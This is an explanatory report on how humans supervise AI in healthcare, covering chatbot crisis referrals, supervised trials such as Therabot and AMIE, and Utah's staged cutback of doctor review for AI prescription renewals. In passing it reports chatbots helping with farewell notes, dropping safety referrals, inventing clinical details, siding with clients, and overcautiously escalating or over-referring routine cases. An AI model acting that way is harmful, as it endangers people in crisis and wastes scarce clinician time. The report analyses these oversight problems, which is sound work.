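Fixed safeguards can also fail in odd ways. ChatGPT Health has a banner that links to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it appeared in only 4 of 14 written cases about suicidal thoughts. Two of the cases described the same man, who had a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case that gave only his symptoms. It appeared in none of the 16 that added normal blood tests, including a thyroid test, although these results would not reassure a counsellor about suicide.

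OpenAI has worked mainly on noticing difficult cases. It acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), it began routing conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models in September 2025. The next month it updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. In difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, experts found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The experts agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings in this and related areas, so what counts as a good answer is partly a matter of opinion.

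In May 2026 OpenAI added "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. These might help ChatGPT catch a hint like the one the counsellor in the invented clinic missed. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests on hard cases, the summaries improved safe responses about suicide and self-harm by 39% across separate conversations.

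Independent evidence also suggests progress. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found leading models less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. Most were still too willing to help with a farewell note when the user's distress was apparent.

### A telephone number or a waiting person

A chatbot's referral is usually just a telephone number. OpenAI's help page, for example, lists 988 as a number that users in the United States can call or text. A counsellor can phone the nurse and hand over the client in person, but a chatbot's user has to pass on her own case while she is in danger.

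Many people won't act on a referral. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people called a crisis line after seeing its number while searching online about suicide. They also note that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, so the simulated users in their study refused the referral up to ten times, with replies such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you."

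The chatbots' first replies were uniform, but their later behaviour differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was usually still recommending it after ten. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

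But repeating the number is not obviously better. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply, as a counsellor might. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but hardly ever asked about safety once the user had changed the subject. Neither approach did much to find out why the user had refused. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% included a question about what was stopping the user. A counsellor can often address a fear of the police or of the cost.

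These tests used the models without the extra instructions and filters that companies add to their apps, and real people give reasons and change their minds. But some people do confide only in chatbots. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a young woman who died by suicide after months of conversations with a ChatGPT "therapist" she called Harry. Her human therapist didn't know she was suicidal, and at the time ChatGPT had no way to alert that therapist or anyone else.

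The alternative is a warm handoff, or attended transfer, as described in a University of Chicago report on the 988 line. The first helper stays until the second has taken over. Software could do something similar by opening a chat with a crisis counsellor in the same window and, with the user's consent, sending a summary so that the user needn't explain everything again. No trial appears to have compared this with displaying a phone number. Evidence from referrals of sick children is discouraging, since roughly a third of families did not complete a trip that a health worker had urged in person, but sending a text message takes much less effort than travelling to a clinic.

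Lawmakers have so far concentrated on referring people to a crisis line. California law requires a company that runs a companion chatbot to have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis service, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the April version of a further bill, AB 1988, the chatbot would also have to pause after two credible expressions of crisis within 72 hours and direct the user to 988, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). This might prompt some people to call, but it would leave those who refuse without a person or a chatbot to talk to. Users could also learn to avoid the words that trigger the pause.

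### Who is on duty

The third link needs a person who is awake and has the time and authority to act. Research projects tend to provide one. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's test of its diagnostic chatbot AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every conversation live by video call. She would interrupt if the patient seemed likely to harm himself or someone else, became very distressed by the chat, might come to clinical harm, or asked to stop. Staff in the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, also stepped in when users seemed to be at risk.

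A person using an ordinary chatbot at home has no supervising clinician to take over a difficult case. If she calls 988, a trained counsellor may answer, but that counsellor does not know her, has not read her conversation with the chatbot, and works for a service whose staffing the chatbot company does not control.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an attempt to pass serious cases from ChatGPT to a person. An adult user names a friend or relative, who has to accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then reviews the case and decides whether to send the contact a short alert, which includes no details of the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a target of under one hour for the review. Parents who have linked their accounts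 to a teenager's can get similar alerts.

The alert is an improvement because the person in danger no longer has to make the call. An hour is also much faster than waiting for the psychologist's review on Friday. But an hour is slow for someone who means to act tonight, and the alert goes to a friend who has no training and may be asleep with her phone off.

The feature also does nothing for a user who has not set it up in advance. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) reported that a new user saw no mention of it when she opened an account, and that it did not work in voice conversations. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no figures. A psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, which may make them reluctant to name anyone. It would therefore be better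 to ask every user to name someone at sign-up, as a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms

A missed emergency can kill someone, while an unnecessary referral usually wastes time and money, so software should lean towards caution. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that 97% of the chatbots' wrong answers in the psychiatric test were too urgent. ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 65% of its answers about patients who could have stayed at home, although it mostly suggested a routine appointment and sent none of them to an emergency department.

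If the software passes on more cases, the clinician takes longer to reach each one, so past a certain point, more cautious software makes patients less safe.

A hypothetical service has 1,000 users a week, 20 of them in danger, and a nurse who can answer 100 referrals in time. On a cautious setting, the software refers 19 of the 20 people in danger and 20% of the other users, for a total of 215 referrals. If the nurse can't tell which are urgent, she reaches fewer than half in time, and about 9 of the people in danger get help. On a less cautious setting, the software refers only 16 of the people in danger and 5% of the other users, for a total of 65. The nurse answers all of them in time, so 16 people in danger get help.

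The service could improve further by hiring a second nurse, or by sorting the referrals so that the nurse sees the worst cases first. But the chatbots in the psychiatric test sorted poorly, choosing the right level of urgency for only 20% of the cases that needed care within a week. If the software marks nearly everything as urgent, the nurse has to sort the referrals herself.

False alarms are a bigger problem when the danger is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A detector that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would raise more than six false alarms for each true one. The company says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. With hundreds of millions of users, it would need either a great many reviewers to check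 the flagged conversations or a threshold high enough to miss some users at risk.

### Every question, at any hour

People who favour AI care can point out that human workers are poor at the first link. The Congolese workers without the new tool failed to check for at least one danger sign in three out of four children. Software with a fixed checklist would ask about every sign every time, even when a person might have skipped one out of tiredness or embarrassment, and it would be available when clinics are closed. People may also tell it things they tell nobody else.

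This argument is right for questions that a user can answer, and a health service should not ignore it. But it applies more to software built around a checklist than to general chatbots. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, the first reply asked about the user's safety in only 73% of conversations, even though every user had just mentioned suicide or a wish to die. A checklist also cannot replace an examination. If a program asks a mother whether her child's chest draws in, she may not know what to look for, whereas a health worker can lift the child's shirt and check.

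Whether an AI is available at any hour also depends on the product. A Crisis Now article describes a user who sent an older version of Claude a message about being suicidal and got a notice that they had reached the message limit. A company can easily fix this by exempting such messages from the limit.

Night cover for the third link is more expensive. Staffing one nurse's post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays. A service that buys software to cover the night has to budget for those jobs, arrange for a crisis service to take its cases, or tell users plainly that nobody will see their messages until morning.

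## The human supervision inside trials of AI care

The best-known trials of AI care paid people to watch the software. In one, staff read every message a therapy chatbot sent. In another, a doctor watched each patient's conversation with a diagnostic chatbot. This supervision was part of what the trials tested, just as the visiting psychiatrist was part of what the MANAS trial in Goa tested.

### Therabot

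A team at Dartmouth College has been developing Therabot, a therapy chatbot in a smartphone app, since 2019. Its language model writes each reply, whereas most earlier therapy chatbots followed a decision tree. The developers trained the model on sample conversations in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy, written by a team that included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial of 210 American adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to get the chatbot app at once and the other 104 to wait eight weeks for it. The app sent its users daily prompts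 to chat for the first four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for the next four.

After four weeks, depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, had fallen by an average of 6.1 points among Therabot's users and 2.6 points among people on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). The best estimate of the app's effect is the difference, 3.5 points. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives a 51% average reduction in symptoms of depression, but that figure includes improvement that would have happened without the app. Anxiety and concerns about weight also fell more among Therabot's users.

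A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people on it know they are getting nothing yet. About a quarter of the participants were also receiving other treatment, and most had a university degree. These weaknesses are common in early trials, and the improvement is still encouraging.

Trained staff checked all of Therabot's replies after it had sent them and contacted the participant if a reply was wrong, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. A participant could therefore read a bad reply before anyone corrected it. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, personally monitored all the messages.

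The second part dealt with emergencies. Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a separate model that looked for signs of a crisis. When it found them, a flashing button let the user connect directly to 988, a crisis text line, or emergency services. Meanwhile, a member of the team called or texted her to assess the danger and, if necessary, arrange more intensive care. Therabot continued the conversation throughout, even if she wouldn't answer the phone.

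Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff intervened about once for every 1,000 messages. That is more than one intervention for every four users, though some users may have needed several. At that rate, a company with 100,000 similar users would have to step in about 26,000 times over a comparable period. To find those occasions the way the trial did, its staff would have to read the replies to some 26 million messages.

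The research team's interventions were probably too few to explain much of the average fall in symptoms. They mainly contributed to safety, and the trial can't separate their effect on safety from the chatbot's, because anyone who mentioned suicide to Therabot and then got a call from the team had also received human care.

Heinz, one of the researchers, told Dartmouth that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health, and that the team had to be equipped to intervene, possibly at once. His colleague Jacobson doubted that most companies selling therapy chatbots employ trained researchers to monitor the conversations.

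### AMIE in a Boston clinic

The safeguards in Google's trial of AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center began with the selection of patients. AMIE took a patient's history before an urgent care appointment and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss there. Brodeur and colleagues accepted only adults whom the clinic's triage staff had already judged not to need emergency care. Each patient had to have a single main complaint, speak English and own a computer. The researchers excluded patients who were known to be pregnant. They also excluded anyone with a mental health complaint, because earlier simulations had not tested AMIE on psychiatric problems.

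This screening still missed two people because their appointment records did not show what they really wanted to discuss. During the chat, one turned out to have a concern related to pregnancy and the other a mental health concern. The researchers removed both from the study.

Seven specialists in internal medicine took turns watching patients' chats with AMIE live, with their cameras and microphones off. They were ready to stop a chat if they saw danger, distress or possible clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Afterwards the supervisor spoke to the patient, answered questions and corrected anything AMIE had got wrong. Within five days the patient saw a different clinician, who was supposed to have a summary and transcript of the chat. The researchers also paused after the first ten patients to read all the transcripts and check that the supervision was working.

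No supervisor stopped any of the 100 completed chats, but on three occasions the supervisor added something during the chat or at the end. One asked about further symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE when it placed a past operation in the future. The date error was trivial, but the absence of stops understates what the supervisors contributed, because the other two remarks concerned emergencies, where an omission can be dangerous.

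AMIE's diagnoses were good for a system that could not examine patients or read their medical records. Eight weeks later, doctors who had not seen AMIE's output determined the final diagnosis for the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities in 90% of cases, among the first three in 75%, and at the top in 56%. No test had confirmed the final diagnosis in about half of all cases, so the standard used to judge AMIE was itself uncertain.

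Other doctors, who did not know whether AMIE or a clinician had produced each output, rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money. The clinicians had examined the patients and could read AMIE's summary first, so the comparison was not between independent opinions.

Clinicians did not always read AMIE's output before the appointment. They returned surveys for 60 of the 98 appointments, and in 16 of those they reported not having had a chance to read it. Research staff had to email the transcripts because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records. A clinician who has not read the transcript can still examine the patient and reach her own diagnosis, but she can't correct the patient's false belief if she doesn't know AMIE encouraged it. A hospital that counts the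 later appointment as a safeguard should check how often clinicians open the transcript beforehand.

The trial also tested two versions of AMIE. After 50 encounters the system had become slow, so the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers expected little loss of quality and may well have been right, but the evidence for each version's safety comes from only about 50 conversations.

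### Sign-off before any advice

Live monitoring occupies a doctor for the whole conversation and then another clinician for the appointment, so it can't save a clinic any staff time. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested an arrangement based on sign-off, which takes less of clinicians' time. Its version of the system, guardrailed AMIE, questions the patient but gives no individual diagnosis or recommendation. A second AI agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain such advice.

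When guardrailed AMIE has enough information, it ends the chat, writes a medical note with its proposed diagnoses and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor reviews both alongside the full transcript, at a time that suits her. She can edit any part of the note or the draft, then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient hears nothing about what might be wrong until the doctor has decided, and the doctor remains accountable for the decision.

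The researchers tested this in 60 simulated cases. Trained actors played each patient three times by text chat, once with guardrailed AMIE, once with a recently qualified primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice. More experienced doctors then reviewed everyone's work without knowing who had done it, and a further panel of doctors rated the results.

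| Measure | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewing doctor approved the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Panel rated the overall result favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

Guardrailed AMIE also asked about more of the warning symptoms that the case writers had listed (64%, against 40% and 52% in the human groups). It sometimes made things up or left things out. In one case it missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely. Such errors were about as common in the human clinicians' notes.

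Sign-off took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. If a consultation takes 20 minutes, sign-off takes 12, so a doctor can deal with five patients an hour instead of three. This would be a real gain for a clinic with a long queue, but it is nowhere near enough to let one doctor supervise a chatbot with thousands of users. The reviewing doctors also found the work mentally tiring, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

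It is less clear that the sign-off improved the care. The reviewing doctors' edits made AMIE's diagnoses better in 7% of cases and worse in 22%. Edits to the human clinicians' diagnoses helped more often, perhaps because there was more to correct. The reviewers did remove invented details and add advice about seeking urgent care, changes that a rating of diagnoses would not capture. Even so, the panel thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately in 43% of AMIE's cases.

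Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the comparison to judge human clinicians. Doctors learn to form and discuss a diagnosis as they take the history, and these doctors had not been trained to withhold it. The reviewers had no training for their task either, and they said in interviews that they wanted more ways to contact the patient. Actors played the patients, and the cases did not represent the mix found in a clinic. People can also disagree about what counts as individual advice, and three raters who had earlier labelled AMIE's dialogues for it agreed only 80% of the time.

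Letting doctors sign off at a convenient time also means that no doctor is watching if a patient describes a heart attack while guardrailed AMIE is taking her history. The researchers count referrals and other interventions as individual advice, so telling her to go to hospital would appear to break the rule against giving it. A clinic that adopts the design should make emergencies an explicit exception and have someone on duty to receive them.

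### Faster checks and lighter ones

Some services fall between live monitoring and sign-off. Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan, answers members' medical questions, and a general practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes. According to Vedadi and colleagues, the doctor can also edit replies or take over the conversation, and at the end reviews the transcript and writes the patient a summary. The service does not let Mo handle high-risk conversations. A wrong answer can still mislead a patient for up to 15 minutes, which is tolerable for a question about a rash but not for one about chest pain.

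More recent studies have used less human attention. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The study randomly assigned people to this chatbot or to one built on the same model with minimal instructions, and analysed 866 conversations with 802 adults. Of those who used the purpose-built chatbot, 74% felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57% of those who used the other.

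Tan and colleagues describe no live monitoring. Three doctors later read a sample of 272 conversations and rated both chatbots highly for medical safety. The researchers drew this sample only from conversations in which the user had finished preparing, so no doctor rated the safety of the 42% that stopped before that point. Most of those users probably got bored or busy, but some may have stopped because the chatbot gave them alarming or useless advice.

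The researchers also limited risk by keeping the task narrow and excluding people with known mental health disorders, sexually transmitted infections or pregnancies. Every user was also supposed to be preparing to see a clinician. Patients' and doctors' ratings were not significantly correlated, so a company can't substitute customer satisfaction for clinical review.

Grow Therapy, an American network of therapists, has gone furthest in replacing live human monitoring with software. It offers clients an AI coach to use between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coach was supervised over 352,649 conversations. One model writes the coach's reply while a second checks the client's message for signs of danger, including suicidal thoughts, psychosis and domestic violence. If the danger looks serious, the software pauses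 the conversation, displays the number of the 988 crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

Clinicians at the company also review some of the conversations. They prioritize chats that triggered safety alerts, received low automated scores or ran unusually long, and add a random sample of the rest. Reviewers noticed that the monitor was unnecessarily interrupting people with panic-like symptoms, so the company adjusted the monitor's threshold. They also found that the coach too readily took the client's side in quarrels.

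The design is thoughtful, and the alert goes to someone who knows the client. But the software stops talking to the client when it finds serious danger, something Therabot's developers deliberately avoided. The evidence is also much weaker than a trial's. Grow Therapy employs most of the paper's authors, and the main figures on benefit are an AI model's ratings of clients' language. The model rated clients as sounding more positive or hopeful by the end of 62% of conversations, for example. Every client also had a human therapist, so the results are weak evidence about how well a coach would work for people using it alone.

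| System | Who or what checks it | When | Can the check stop a harmful reply before the user reads it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Trained staff read every reply | After sending | No |
| AMIE in Boston | A doctor watches every chat | Live, with a debrief | No, but she can step in at once |
| Guardrailed AMIE | Software screens every reply; a doctor approves the advice | Before sending | Yes |
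| Mo | A doctor rates every reply | Within 15 minutes | No |
| Google's visit-preparation chatbot | Doctors read a sample | After the conversation | No |
| Grow Therapy's coach | Software checks every client message; clinicians read a selection | Live, then afterwards | Partly: software can pause the chat when the client seems to be in danger |

Google has launched a larger, nationwide study of AI in virtual care with the health provider Included Health, described in Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Google Research's *SymptomAI* studied AI interviews about symptoms with 13,917 participants. Studies of that size could measure much rarer failures than the Boston trial could, if clinicians read enough of the conversations.

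### How much rare intervention shows

None of these studies compared the same AI with and without human supervision, so their results apply to supervised AI, just as the results from Goa and Harare apply to supervised counsellors. Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot with a team that read its messages and called its users. A company that offered Therabot without that team would be selling a treatment the trial did not test.

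The Boston trial was also small. Doctors stopped none of the 100 chats, but by the rule of thumb for events that never occur in a sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, if AMIE had talked to the patients for all 1,452 urgent care visits that the clinic scheduled during the study, a doctor should have stopped more than 40 of the chats. If the three remarks count as interventions, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 9%.

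There is a good case for reading the rare interventions more optimistically, as some evidence that AMIE needs less supervision. The true rate of necessary stops could just as well be close to zero, and the stop rules were broad. More importantly, AMIE did not learn from the doctors watching it, so in the chats where the supervisor said nothing until the end, the patient read just what an unwatched AMIE would have written. The same record would be weaker evidence for a new counsellor, because it would partly reflect what her supervisor had taught her.

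This argument is sound, but only for the patients the trial admitted. Triage staff had already removed the emergencies, and nobody in the study went on to emergency care, so AMIE never had to send a real patient there. Brodeur and colleagues also note that patients knew a doctor was watching, which probably discouraged them from testing or misleading the chatbot. A person alone at home might push harder for the answer she wants. The argument doesn't apply to therapy, because Therabot's staff had to step in more than once for every four users.

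For a task like AMIE's, with screened patients and an appointment within days, a service probably doesn't need a doctor watching every chat in the long run, but showing that takes more cases. To be reasonably confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 chats need stopping, researchers would have to see about 3,000 in a row without a stop. At 20 minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of a doctor's time. They could do much of the counting in less time by reading transcripts the next day, provided someone was on duty for emergencies in the meantime. In some pilots, clinicians similarly review every decision at first and fewer as the record of safe cases grows.

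## Removing clinician review of AI decisions in stages

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has given Doctronic, a company with a medical chatbot, permission to use an AI system to renew patients' prescriptions, with doctors checking fewer of its decisions as the pilot goes on. The office can suspend particular state rules for a company for a limited time to see how its product performs.

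The office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025. The service went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce announced it the next month in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), which called it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country.

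### From request to renewal

The steps are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). All three parties signed the agreement, although its title still says "draft". An outside company first verifies the patient's identity. The patient then photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks that the name matches hers and reads the drug and dose. Next, it searches Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.

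The AI then asks her why she takes the drug, whether it is working, what side effects she has had, what else she takes and what she is allergic to. It also asks about recent changes in her health and whether she has had the blood tests the drug requires. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can send it back to a doctor.

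The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. It works from a list of about 190 common drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptive pills and treatments for high blood pressure. Doctronic left injections off the list but, at launch, included blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms.

### How much the doctors check

The signed agreement for Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah reduces doctors' review in phases. In phase one, a doctor must approve the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients in total before any renewal goes to a pharmacy, which is the kind of sign-off that Google's researchers tested with AMIE. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and doctors review every decision afterwards. In phase three, review drops to a sample of 5% to 10% of renewals each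 month. Some published accounts differ from the agreement. Some put the first threshold at 250 patients for each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases.

The office's director can amend this plan in writing, but none of the changes the state has announced affects the thresholds. In April 2026, officials still said phase two required a clinician's review soon after each prescription.

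Requiring 250 patients per drug class, rather than 250 in total, would have covered at least 2,250 patients, because the drug list has at least nine classes. With 250 patients in total and about 190 drugs, doctors would see one or two patients per drug on average. Most patients will be taking the same few common drugs, so some of the others could reach phase two before a doctor has checked a single renewal for them.

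The state wants Doctronic to reach 250 patients and show consistent safety before phase one ends. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all of them from phase one. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review each recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, that doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the case. Overall, 97% of the recommended renewals were accepted by at least one doctor. Doctors considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

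For every 1,000 requests, that means the AI recommended 720 renewals. The first doctor questioned about 65 of these, and about 22 were accepted by neither doctor. The other 280 requests went to a doctor, including about 87 that the reviewers thought the AI could have handled.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent evaluation. The 97% figure is also generous, because a second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, so her opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If she had also looked at some of the approved renewals, she would probably have questioned a few.

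A fairer comparison is how often two doctors agree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. This is encouraging, but the doctors judged from the information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention one, two doctors could agree with the renewal and both be wrong.

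Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that, before the pilot, the state had cited more than 99% agreement between the AI and doctors. That figure seems to come from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic's two founders were among the study's authors. Urgent care and renewals are different tasks, so the 91% does not mean that the AI got worse.

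The state's slides describe the overcautious escalations as good, but Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This change would save doctors' time, but the phase-one reviews would then be evidence about an earlier, more cautious version of the system.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, also reports that Doctronic rated the disagreements between doctors and the AI as ranging from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Outside security testers found potential weaknesses when they deliberately misused the system, but the office considered harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because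 it had left most measures of them to the later phases.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot at once, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that judgement, it warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

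The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026), the heads of the two agencies replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also said the board should have reached its position in a public meeting.

This was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it did not address the later phases, in which the AI renews prescriptions by itself. The American College of Physicians made the same objection to those phases in a letter to the board's chair. It opposed any proposal for an AI to approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time.

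The state made a better case in May, when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) pointed out in a policy memo that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. A covering clinician may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results. A Utah pharmacist can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. The memo also cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and some of them might otherwise go without their medicine. The board was comparing the AI with a careful doctor who knows the patient, which many patients don't have.

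The office conceded, however, that a pharmacist or an emergency doctor can talk to the patient face to face, and that past records matter most for patients with long-term illnesses, like Doctronic's. It still decided not to require access to those records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they declined.

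One argument in the memo was that the drug list already excluded the drugs for which full records would matter most. That is hard to reconcile with the stricter rules the memo proposed for several drugs still on the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to have current lab results on file, answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and see a doctor at about 90 days. Patients on chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure, would need a blood test. The office wanted flecainide removed, and the slides for the board later listed one drug as removed.

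These proposals followed public criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, so some of the pilot's most concrete safety changes began with outside professionals reading the drug list. A review of a couple of hundred cases might not have included any patients taking flecainide.

Relations have since improved. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that one member complained in June that the discussion had begun with "how do we do this" instead of whether to do it. The office and the board then set up a joint working group. The Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

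### More pilots in Utah

Seven months after the January announcement, Doctronic was still in phase one. The agreement originally ran for 12 months from October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year, so most of the planned reduction in review can happen only under an extension. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe.

Other companies have followed, including Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. A doctor reviews its first 250 requests. The AI must immediately escalate cases listed by the Utah Department of Commerce, including those with any sign of suicidality or mania, a severe side effect or a pregnancy. The AI is not allowed to renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines.

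In the autumn, the state let an AI start patients on a drug for the first time. Nolla Health's app prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne to adults, using photographs of the face and answers to set questions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the app can only choose from treatment plans approved in advance and does not handle severe acne or prescribe tablets. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews the decisions daily. After that, doctors check a sample every week. The pilot runs until October 2027.

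Two other pilots had not started when ASCO AI in Oncology reported on them in October 2026. August AI plans to authorise routine refills, and Expect Fitness plans to design pelvic floor exercises for women. The state has asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

### The arithmetic of staged review

Staged review resembles the apprenticeship model for lay counsellors, in which a beginner earns more freedom by doing well under close supervision. It is a sensible way to find common faults while a doctor can still stop them, but it provides much weaker evidence about rare errors.

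Suppose doctors review prescription renewals for 250 patients and find no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of patients reviewed. At that rate, a service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year would make 1,200 serious errors. If doctors also found no serious errors for the next 1,000 patients, the plausible maximum would fall to 0.24%, or 240 errors a year.

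| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, first prescriptions for acne |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 patients |
| Doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | Weekly |
| Highest plausible rate of serious error if the first stage finds none | 1.2% | 3% |
| The same, if the first two stages find none | 0.24% | 0.5% |

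Nolla's weaker evidence may be acceptable, since a badly chosen acne cream rarely does lasting harm, but a missed bleed in someone on a blood thinner could kill. It would make more sense to set the number of reviewed cases for each drug by the harm an error could do than to use one threshold for a list that covers both vitamin D and blood thinners.

These figures also hold only if the doctors recognise every serious error they see, and if later patients and later versions of the software resemble the earlier ones. Doctronic's three phases include no return to full review when the company adjusts the AI or adds a drug. The state could amend the plan to require this. The precaution would take little of doctors' time, because a few hundred renewals take far less time than a few hundred consultations.

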